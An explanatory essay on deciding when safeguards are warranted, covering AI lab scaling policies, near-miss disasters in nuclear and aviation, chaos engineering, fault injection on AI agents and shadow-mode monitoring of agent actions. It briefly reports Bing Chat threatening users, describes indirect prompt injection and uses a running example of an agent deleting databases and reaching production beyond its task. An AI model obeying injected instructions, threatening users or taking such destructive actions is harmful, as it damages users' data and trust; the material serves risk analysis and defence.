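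Unlike a list, an argument can adapt to a new model, but it is also easier to stretch. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the company's own argument is good enough. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but that the value of the policy change depends on how Anthropic carries it out.

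OpenAI is also revising its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In its own August post, OpenAI promises an approach that covers training as well as release and requires stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage, including sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

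Rules like these can accumulate without making anyone safer. Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Safety clutter*, a study of work done for the sake of safety that does not make operations safer. Clutter grows when organisations duplicate a procedure, apply it where the risk is absent or specify it in too much detail. Procedures are easy to add after a scare and hard to remove, because anyone who proposes removing one seems to be arguing against safety.

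Anthropic's policy originally required it to evaluate its models every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because teams were rushing to complete frequent tests instead of improving them. Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts".

The remedy is to decide in advance what would justify removing a safeguard. Anthropic did this with ASL-3 when it said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The team could agree to drop its check if the check fails to stop planted test commands, or once the agent no longer has credentials that can delete data. A year without an accident would not be a good enough reason, since that is also the expected result if the check works and accidents are rare.

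### The evidence dilemma in public policy

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a government-commissioned review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

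Bommasani and colleagues, mostly academic AI researchers, put more weight on the first danger. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they argue that governments should adopt "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". They want research to establish the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The argument resembles the lean programmer's, because a government that regulates on a guess may regulate the wrong thing, and laws are harder to remove than code.

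Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study easily measured harms more than others. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of the seventeen people who wrote it. Readers should know about these affiliations, but they do not show that the article's argument is wrong.

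Their own proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because it produces the missing information. For the team, logging every command corresponds to process regulation, and the check that blocks commands corresponds to substantive regulation.

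The two groups disagree less than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no particular role in either. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and a slightly larger group say that policy should follow evidence and also help produce it faster. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much governments should require by law now. Casper and colleagues are probably too quick to call the cost of a registration rule "practically negligible" and to treat most paperwork as a light burden. Anthropic's rushed evaluations show that even a requirement to gather evidence can take time away from gathering better evidence.

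They have a stronger point about incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent can use the documents in court. The team's FMEA table could be used this way if the agent later destroyed the customer records and the engineers had done nothing. A company therefore has a reason not to write the analysis unless someone requires it, even though the analysis may be the only possible case for a safeguard before the first accident.

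## Near misses and why organisations discount them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The deleted staging database was a near miss if the same mistake could have hit production. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a team can learn from them before a disaster happens.

### Estimating a rare disaster

Safety analysts call an event a precursor if it would have led to a disaster had something else also gone wrong. The expected rate of disasters is

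how often the precursor occurs × the chance that a precursor becomes a disaster.

Suppose the team's log shows that in ten weeks the agent connected to the production database 20 times during tasks that concerned only staging, but deleted nothing there. At that rate, it would make about 104 wrong connections a year. If one in 1,000 would end in the loss of the database, the risk is about 10 per cent a year, ten times what the engineers believed, and the expected loss is $208,000 a year. If only one in 10,000 would, the risk is about 1 per cent a year, as the engineers believed, and the expected loss is about $21,000 a year.

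The log gives a fairly precise rate of wrong connections. With 20 in ten weeks, the 95 per cent interval runs from 12 to 31. The chance that a wrong connection ends badly is harder to estimate, because none has yet, but the team can break it into steps. If one staging session in 50 includes a destructive command, and trials on a copy show that one such command in 20 would wipe out the production data, the chance is one in 1,000.

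That multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. A mislabelled configuration file might send the agent to production when it is clearing out old databases, which would make the true chance much higher.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A misleading water-level reading led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the operators realised what was wrong and closed a second valve. The fuel was not damaged.

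On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling. This reactor was at 97 per cent power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. After Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to give other plants clearer instructions. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island found that the company had not done so before the accident.

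The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now looks for such events systematically. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in response to a September 1978 report, published a year after Davis-Besse and six months before Three Mile Island. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) dates the programme's start to the summer of 1979 and its first major report to June 1982.

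The programme's staff read plants' event reports and inspection reports, and calculate how close each event came to severe core damage. For an event such as a stuck valve, they take what went wrong as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. For equipment that was broken when it wasn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. It raises the lower limit at plants where routine shutdowns could easily pass it, to keep attention on more serious events.

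Many precursors are uneventful. The NRC's list for 2024 includes emergency diesel generators with a failed electrical part or a leaking oil cap, faults that lasted three to six months. The team's equivalent would be a production backup that had been failing unnoticed for three months, which would count as a near miss even if no agent had deleted anything.

One in a million is a very low threshold, but reaching it first prompts an analysis, much as a safety signal does at a drug regulator.

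### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made the cabin floor above it partly collapse, which damaged the control cables in the floor. The crew landed the plane by varying the thrust of the engines. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973).

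An earlier, smaller warning came from three airlines, which reported that the electric motors on the door latches sometimes failed. In a bulletin on 30 May, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, described the fault as a cause of flight delays and recommended thicker wiring. The change was voluntary, and American had not made it when the door came off 13 days later.

After Windsor, the NTSB recommended a lock that nobody could close unless its pins were fully in place, and a way to protect the cabin floor if the hold lost pressure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, could make such changes compulsory. The FAA later wrote that it had drafted a directive on the door but never released it. Instead it accepted McDonnell Douglas's proposal to issue service bulletins, which airlines did not legally have to follow. Washington Monthly called this a "gentlemen's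 agreement" in a 1979 article on air safety.

Fifteen days after Windsor, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at the subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo to his superiors. He predicted that DC-10 cargo doors would come open again over the next 20 years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. In terms of the formula, he thought this precursor had more than a 50% chance of becoming a disaster.

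On 3 March 1974 the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 at about 11,000 feet, shortly after it left Paris. The damage was worse than at Windsor, partly because more people were sitting above the hold, which put more weight on the floor. The crew lost control, and the aircraft crashed 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

The manufacturer's records listed all the recommended changes to the door as complete, but nobody had fitted a support plate meant to stop anyone forcing the handle shut. The floor still had no adequate protection against a loss of pressure. The French investigators concluded that regulators should issue compulsory directives whenever safety is at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

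In this case, the FAA had enough evidence to identify the fault and draft the remedy within months, but it never checked that every aircraft had received it. If the team responds to its near miss by narrowing the agent's credentials, someone should test the fix by logging in with the new credentials and trying to delete a dummy production table.

### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reading had set off the aircraft's new flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA sent airlines instructions for handling such a failure. Then, in an analysis dated 3 December 2018, it projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if the software stayed as it was. The FAA assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to cope with a false activation, which implies about 1,500 false activations.

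Fifteen crashes over 30 to 45 years would average one every two or three years, and Boeing expected to have new software much sooner. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of false activation, killing 157 people.

The weakest part of the estimate was the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail, and a near miss had already cast doubt on it. The evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had developed the same fault on another flight. Its crew recovered with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. In December, the known record was one crash in two false activations. If one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two activations is only 2 per cent. After the second crash, the record was two in three, which has a chance of about one in 3,400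 under the same assumption.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the FAA. Investigators knew about the first recovery only because the aircraft crashed the next day, and other crews could have recovered from the same fault without anyone recording it. But if one crew in 100 failed to recover, it would take about 200 false activations to expect two crashes. If one crew in ten would fail, the same calculation gives 150 crashes, and it is hard to imagine the FAA accepting even a few months of that risk.

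A team can make the same mistake by assuming that engineers will catch 99 of every 100 dangerous commands held for approval. It could test that figure by planting harmless commands that look dangerous and counting how many the engineers approve.

### The collision in Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that data showing repeated close encounters had been available, but the FAA had neither analysed the data adequately nor acted in time.

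Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. That is about 15,200 encounters. In March 2025, the NTSB counted 85 of them in which the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Separate radar data going back to 2018 show 348 occasions when a helicopter on one of two routes past the airport came within 500 feet of an airplane.

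The absence of collisions in 15,200 encounters is only limited evidence of safety. By the medical rule of three, it rules out only collision rates above about one in 5,000. At 390 encounters a month, that still allows a collision about every 13 months.

Air traffic controllers had recognised the danger without this arithmetic. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place. A group of controllers then proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route, known as Route 4, and in later years they again proposed moving it. Members of the group recalled that senior FAA managers did not explain why they rejected the idea. The group also asked for "hotspots" on the helicopter chart to warn pilots of the danger. The FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

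A helicopter following the route along the river's east bank at the maximum recommended height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane approaching runway 33, and less if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river. The FAA requires an annual review of such routes but could not document any for this chart. It removed the dangerous section of the route 44 days after the collision.

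Much of the evidence also never reached people who could have used it. Army helicopters flew these routes regularly, but the Army did not collect flight data that would have shown how often they flew too high. Helicopter pilots often didn't learn that they had triggered a collision alarm in an airliner. When one helicopter operator found out, it changed its procedures. The lesson for a team running agents is to report an agent's near misses to the people who assign its tasks as well as the people who maintain it.

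### What the experiments found

A near miss shows that the precursor can happen and that it does not always end in disaster. A careful observer would use both facts. Suppose a team starts by expecting one precursor every four years, with the same loose prior as before, and a one-in-ten chance that each becomes a disaster. In the first year it has one harmless near miss. Its estimate of the precursor rate doubles to one every two years. If the team gives its one-in-ten estimate the same weight as a record of ten precursors, one of which ended in disaster, the near miss lowers that estimate only slightly, to one in 11. The estimated disaster rate rises from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent a year, so the team should be more worried than before.

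People often become less worried after a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making at Georgetown University, showed this in several experiments. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) describes the first, in which students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, but gave the manager who had failed significantly different ratings, although only luck separates a near miss from a failure.

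In a later experiment, students were paid to run a simulated Mars rover day to day, with a risk of wheel damage. Everyone received the same failure data, but the Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that only some also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose riskier options. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This matters for teams that rely on better statistics, because an engineer can accept a 10 per cent annual probability of failure and still not feel that it calls for action.

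How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested people with varying expertise on decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Those who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses.

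*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a further experiment, in which some participants heard about an earlier hurricane that had threatened but done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves from the next hurricane than people who had heard nothing, or who had heard about a near miss with visible damage. Their general willingness to take risks was the same, but they were more optimistic, which may explain the difference. Expertise may not help much, since Newswise reports that the same researchers found a similar effect in professional risk experts.

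Most of these experiments asked people about imaginary situations, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon herself cites a 1998 study of South Carolina residents who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. The unnecessary evacuation had little influence on whether they left for Hurricane Fran later that summer. But these residents had taken precautions the first time, unlike people who ignored a warning and were fine.

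The easiest remedy the experiments suggest is to change how incident reports describe near misses. "Engineers restored staging from backup and no customers noticed" describes a resilient near miss. "The agent's credentials would have allowed the same command on production, where there is no backup" describes the same event as a vulnerable one. Both are accurate, but readers of the second are probably more likely to pay for a safeguard.

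### Normalisation of deviance

A whole organisation can also come to accept warning signs as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had not expected this, but each time the shuttle returned safely they found reasons to treat the damage as acceptable. When Challenger launched on a very cold morning, the seals failed completely and the shuttle broke up shortly afterwards.

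Homendy applies the idea to Washington. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airplanes and keep clear of them. Pilots were supposed to see an airplane before asking to do this, but an Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered before he had seen distant traffic, so controllers could believe a pilot was watching an airplane when he was not. These shortcuts, which people in the airport's control tower called "make it work", kept busy traffic moving and nothing went wrong, so nobody had much reason to stop.

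Organisations also stop counting near misses that they have come to see as normal. An FAA system that automatically flags risky encounters produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. A team that runs AI agents and records only commands that violate its policy would overlook near misses in the same way, because an agent's permissions can allow a dangerous command.

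Security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. His main concern is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or file. Rehberger argues that companies know models do not reliably follow their owners' instructions, yet let them take consequential actions based on untrusted text. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful or stop checking what agents do. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger as writing that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

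Willison had been worrying about the same problem, and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack caused real economic harm and made headlines. OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that his worry was reasonable, although the break-in was a different kind of failure from prompt injection.

Rehberger argues by analogy and gives no count of near misses. Relaxing oversight after many good runs can also be reasonable if the runs are relevant and the possible losses are small. A team can judge whether it was reasonable by asking what changed before it stopped checking. A new permission limit that blocks the dangerous commands would be a good reason to stop, and a much stronger one than the last 500 approvals having caused no trouble, particularly if no attacker had yet tried to mislead the agent.

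### How many warnings lead nowhere

Anyone who investigates a disaster can usually find a warning that someone ignored. The cases above are therefore less persuasive than they seem, because they are famous only for how they ended. A cargo door that had one fault and never failed again would get little attention. The people in charge at the time also had many other warnings to deal with. According to Washington Monthly, the NTSB issued 71 aviation recommendations in 1977, and 56 were still waiting for FAA action in mid-1978. A regulator could not have known which would matter most.

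The nuclear programme gives a better idea of the odds, because its staff review events whether or not an accident follows. According to *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, an article from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, of which 262, or 0.42 per cent, were precursors. The table groups the precursors by how likely they were to lead to core damage. The last column multiplies the number of events in each group by the group's lowest probability.

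| Chance of core damage | Events | Expected accidents, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 140 | 0.014 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 71 | 0.0007 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 25 | 0.00003 |

By this rough measure, three events account for more than 80 per cent of the risk. Most precursors are not followed by an accident, and an organisation that gave all 262 the same attention would waste most of its effort. Significant precursors have become rare. In a later summary covering ten years, the NRC counted 138 precursors and dated the last significant one to 2002, when Davis-Besse had several faults at once.

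Too many warnings can also do harm. Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance. In the 30 minutes before the Washington collision, conflict alerts were audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. The last one was real, and he responded about six seconds after it began.

A fair test of near misses should therefore define a warning before the outcome is known and count every event that meets the definition, including those nobody remembers. It also needs the exposure, which for Washington was 944,179 airline flights over the same 39 months, so about one in 62 involved a close encounter. The comparison should include other airports that had similar encounters but no collision. Homendy points out that there is still no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close", which makes airports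 hard to compare. The NTSB has asked the FAA to create one, along with a public database of encounters.

The test also has to separate the warnings that people acted on from those they ignored. If an airline repairs a faulty door and it never fails again, the warning may look like a false alarm even though it led to a repair that worked. Counting it as a false alarm would make near misses seem less dangerous than they are. Counting accidents that had no warning would also help, since a team that responds perfectly to every near miss can still lose its database in a way it has never seen.

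Whether a warning deserves a response depends on the cost of responding and the size of the possible loss, as well as the odds. If one wrong connection in 1,000 would destroy a $2 million database, each carries an expected loss of $2,000, and 104 of them a year carry an expected loss of $208,000. Having an engineer spend an hour investigating each one would cost the team about $10,400 a year. Nearly all of those investigations would find nothing serious, but finding and removing a single cause of the wrong connections could prevent most of the expected loss.

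## Gathering evidence without waiting for harm

Near misses do less harm than accidents, but the team still has to wait for them. It can get some of the same evidence sooner by deliberately causing failures where they do little damage, or by running a proposed safeguard without letting it block anything. Neither method helps much unless the team has agreed how it will respond to the results.

### Breaking things on purpose

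For years Netflix has run a program called Chaos Monkey, which shuts down random servers in its live system. It runs only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Servers would fail anyway, but the program makes failures common enough that engineers design for them.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that grew out of this. An engineer picks a measure of normal operation, which at Netflix is the number of videos users start each second. She predicts that a particular failure will not change it, causes that failure for a small group of users, and compares them with an unaffected group. Netflix repeats such experiments automatically, because engineers constantly change the system and each change makes earlier results less reliable. A team that replaces the model in its agent has the same reason to repeat its tests.

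*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that Netflix later built to run these experiments. The platform can cause a failure, for 1 per cent of users, in the service that records where a viewer stopped watching, with another 1 per cent as a control group. It ends an experiment early if customers are suffering too much, and all experiments together may affect at most 5 per cent of a region's traffic. One to four engineers spent about three years building it, and at first only a few teams used it regularly.

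The platform revealed badly chosen time limits and services that mattered more than their owners thought. It also gave false reassurance. In one experiment, the rest of the system kept working when a service returned errors. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory other programs use to find them, a kind of failure the experiment had not tested.

Google's disaster drills test people as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a 2012 account of these yearly drills, describes a simulated earthquake in which staff took down a data centre near the company's headquarters and disconnected the headquarters too. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, which were now unreachable. Login systems then failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the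 right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the conference line could hold only 40. According to the same account, a drill occupies hundreds of staff for several days, and some drills have caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

The team whose staging database was deleted could run a much smaller drill. It could fill a copy of the production database with invented records, label the copy "staging" in a configuration file, and ask the agent to clear out old test databases. The team would then time how long it takes to restore the copy from backup. The drill would take one engineer two days and cost about $1,600.

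A drill like this takes few runs because every trial includes the hazard. Suppose a wrong label turns up in one run in 1,000. The team would then see as many wrong labels in 60 trials as in 60,000 ordinary runs, which would take the agent more than a year. If the agent deletes nothing in those trials, the medical rule of three puts the chance of a deletion when the label is wrong below one in 20. The trials don't test hazards that the engineers did not think to set up.

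### Fault injection on AI agents

Agents act through outside tools, so researchers mostly inject faults into tool calls. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can return an error or delay, alter or withhold a reply. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers classified 57,240 discussions of problems and changes in 1,774 open-source projects.

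They then ran 25 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one. The final set of runs took about 58 hours of agent time, which many teams could manage. But both models were open-weight and from the same family, and 91 per cent of the faults in the mix were permanent because people tend to report faults that persist. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the experiment a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of how often tools fail.

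Agents seem to cope better with obvious failures than with silent ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations, which passed about nine in ten trials in which a tool failed outright, but just under half of those in which the tool returned bad data. An example of bad data would be a configuration file that labels production as staging.

Fault injection can also show which safeguards are worth adding. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied tool calls that are interrupted after the agent has changed something but before it receives confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may make the change twice. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses through several versions of the software around an agent and crashed that software at chosen points. With every safeguard on, none of 200 crash and replay trials produced a repeated change, compared with 117 in each simpler version.

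The full version, with that protection, ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the version without safeguards. When Xu made the software's evidence log fail, 75 of 100 trials ended without a clear outcome, because the software would not mark an action as finished without a record. Refusing actions that lacked valid authorisation stopped all 100 unauthorised actions in the test, with no measured loss of speed. A team with these results could add the authorisation check immediately and require more evidence before adding the other safeguards.

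*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information, for example by having a tool report that it had changed a flight booking when it had not. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 27 of those runs, the evidence appeared only after the agent had first used the information, so the agent ignored the evidence in at most 17 of the 44. The remedies for the two groups also differ, and in the 27 runs, a rule that the agent must read the booking back before reporting success might have been enough.

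Small samples are another problem. Gupta (2026) reports in *ReliabilityBench* that a simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults and a more elaborate one from 35 of 52. If the two designs were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises customers to run fault experiments on their agents outside production at least monthly, and to hold drills every quarter. It also tells them to write down in advance what counts as a pass, which makes it harder to excuse a bad result.

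### Shadow mode

A check in shadow mode examines every action and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Some products now include this as a setting. AWS, for example, lets customers set one of their agents' policies to "log only" while the others stay in force. To use shadow mode, a team needs a working draft of the check and someone to review what it flags.

Suppose the team runs its check in shadow mode on 10,000 agent actions, of which five are harmful. The check catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore flags four of the five harmful actions, along with 1 per cent of the other 9,995, or about 100. Only four of its 104 alarms are real. In general, if r is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the check catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

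rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

The false alarm rate matters far more here than the catch rate because r is so small. Raising the catch rate to 100 per cent would add only one real alarm. The check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.04 per cent for half of its alarms to be real.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a check of this kind, which reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those actions. The table applies those rates to the same 10,000 actions.

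| Check | Harmful actions caught, of 5 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's check | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Anthropic's first filter alone | 4.7 | 850 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's two stages together | 4.2 | 40 | 9% |

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions, but had only 52 real harmful actions on which to measure misses. The two stages missed 17 per cent of the harmful actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

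The team would likewise know its check's false alarm rate much more precisely than its catch rate. After 10,000 actions, it would know that the false alarm rate was between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. But four catches out of five are consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. To measure the catch rate, the engineers would have to plant harmful-looking commands as tests. They would also have to find the harmful action that the check missed, either by reading a random sample of the actions it let through or by searching old transcripts for damage.

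Shadow mode can reveal a check's false alarms before the check enters normal use. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check for fabricated content in a deployed agent system. On its first day in shadow mode, the check wrongly flagged star ratings from about ten sources because the ratings repeated the same words. In normal use, that error would have recurred every day. The developers fixed it within hours, and the check flagged nothing over the next 26 days. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but it doesn't show that the check still catches fabricated content.

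In a larger trial, *Owner-Harm* (2026) ran a new check alongside existing rules on 30,204 agent calls. The two agreed 99.47 per cent of the time. The new check flagged 157 calls that the old rules had allowed, and wrongly flagged four. However, the system's own developer reviewed a sample of the disagreements, knowing what the check had decided. Agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, because both systems may have allowed the same harmful call. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) similarly argues that disagreements between an old policy and a new one show which cases to examine, but do not give an error rate unless someone independently labels the cases.

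Shadow mode also lets every harmful action happen, so the team should first withdraw any access that would let the agent destroy production data.

### Whether to block by default

A check with 96 per cent false alarms can still be worth using to block actions, depending on how much damage a wrong block does. In the example, blocking prevents four harmful actions and stops about 100 harmless ones, so it is worthwhile whenever a harmful action does more than 25 times as much damage as a wrong block, leaving aside the cost of building the check.

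If a wrong block takes five minutes of an engineer's time, worth about $8, blocking saves money when the harmful action would cost more than about $210. A staging deletion that costs $5,000 is well above that threshold. If a wrong block instead halts an overnight job and wastes $1,000, the harmful action has to cost more than $25,000, so blocking is justified only for commands that threaten production.

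Asking a person to approve each flagged action may offer little protection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of its coding agent's requests. In an experiment, it also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests. The testers stopped the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while the automated check would have blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

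If the team's engineers did no better than the testers, they would stop about 0.5 harmful actions on average instead of four. They would probably do somewhat better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also sells the check that performed better. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask people about very few actions.

Anthropic's check instead makes wrong blocks less disruptive. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to just one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Even so, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The team could also treat high-stakes actions separately, blocking commands that could do irreversible damage and only recording the rest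 until it knows how disruptive wrong blocks are.

### Written triggers

A team that debates every result from scratch can always find a reason to wait. It can instead write down, before anything is at stake, which events will start which work and by when.

Google's error budgets are a model for this. If a service's target is to handle 99.9 per cent of requests correctly, its budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 errors for a million requests in four weeks. Under Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018), a team whose service exceeds its budget halts all releases, except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, the team must hold a review that produces at least one top-priority task. Disputes go to the company's chief technology officer.

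Such a policy needs agreement beforehand. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says that everyone with a stake in the service must have approved the target, the people responsible for meeting it must believe they can, and the organisation must have committed to using the budget in its decisions.

Since the budget for losing the production database is zero, the team's triggers have to be smaller events, as in this invented example.

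| Event | Work that follows | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent connects to production during a staging task | An engineer finds the cause | Two working days |
| The agent deletes a mislabelled database in a drill | The team withdraws its right to delete until it passes | Same day |
| The agent deletes three staging databases in the first quarter | The team starts building the $100,000 check | Two weeks |
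| The team changes the agent's model | The engineers repeat every drill | Before the new model starts work |

The threshold formula gives three, assuming that one deletion in 50 would hit production. Because the check takes eight weeks to build, this trigger could leave the agent unchecked for another ten weeks. If deletions continue at the rate that set off the trigger, the team should expect about two more in that time.

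People can also argue after the event that a trigger shouldn't apply. Thurgood's policy lets a team continue with new features if a company-wide network problem caused the errors, or if the errors affected no users. Those exceptions are reasonable, but a team under pressure may decide that most of its errors qualify. People can also weaken the penalty. Google Cloud (2018) notes that a large outage on one day could freeze releases for a month, and says, "In practice, this may not be acceptable." It recommends releasing much less often instead, which leaves a lot of room for negotiation.

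Some disagreements about whether a trigger has been met are preventable. A program can count database deletions, whereas people have to decide whether an incident was "serious". The team can also test the trigger on hypothetical edge cases, as Google Cloud did with one of its policies. For example, it might decide in advance whether to count the deletion of a temporary database that the agent created itself. If the engineers still want to override a trigger, they should have to say which assumption has changed, and someone outside the team should decide.

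### Whether anyone finishes the work

Drills and incident reviews prevent nothing until someone fixes the problems they reveal. In *Where does the time go after you resolve an incident?*, Eryn Carman analysed 14,000 follow-up tasks at companies using the incident-management service incident.io and found a median completion time of seven days. That is encouraging, but the median doesn't show how many tasks people abandon. Another incident.io article, *Why post-mortem action items die*, says the most common frustration the company hears about incident reviews is how to get the follow-ups done.

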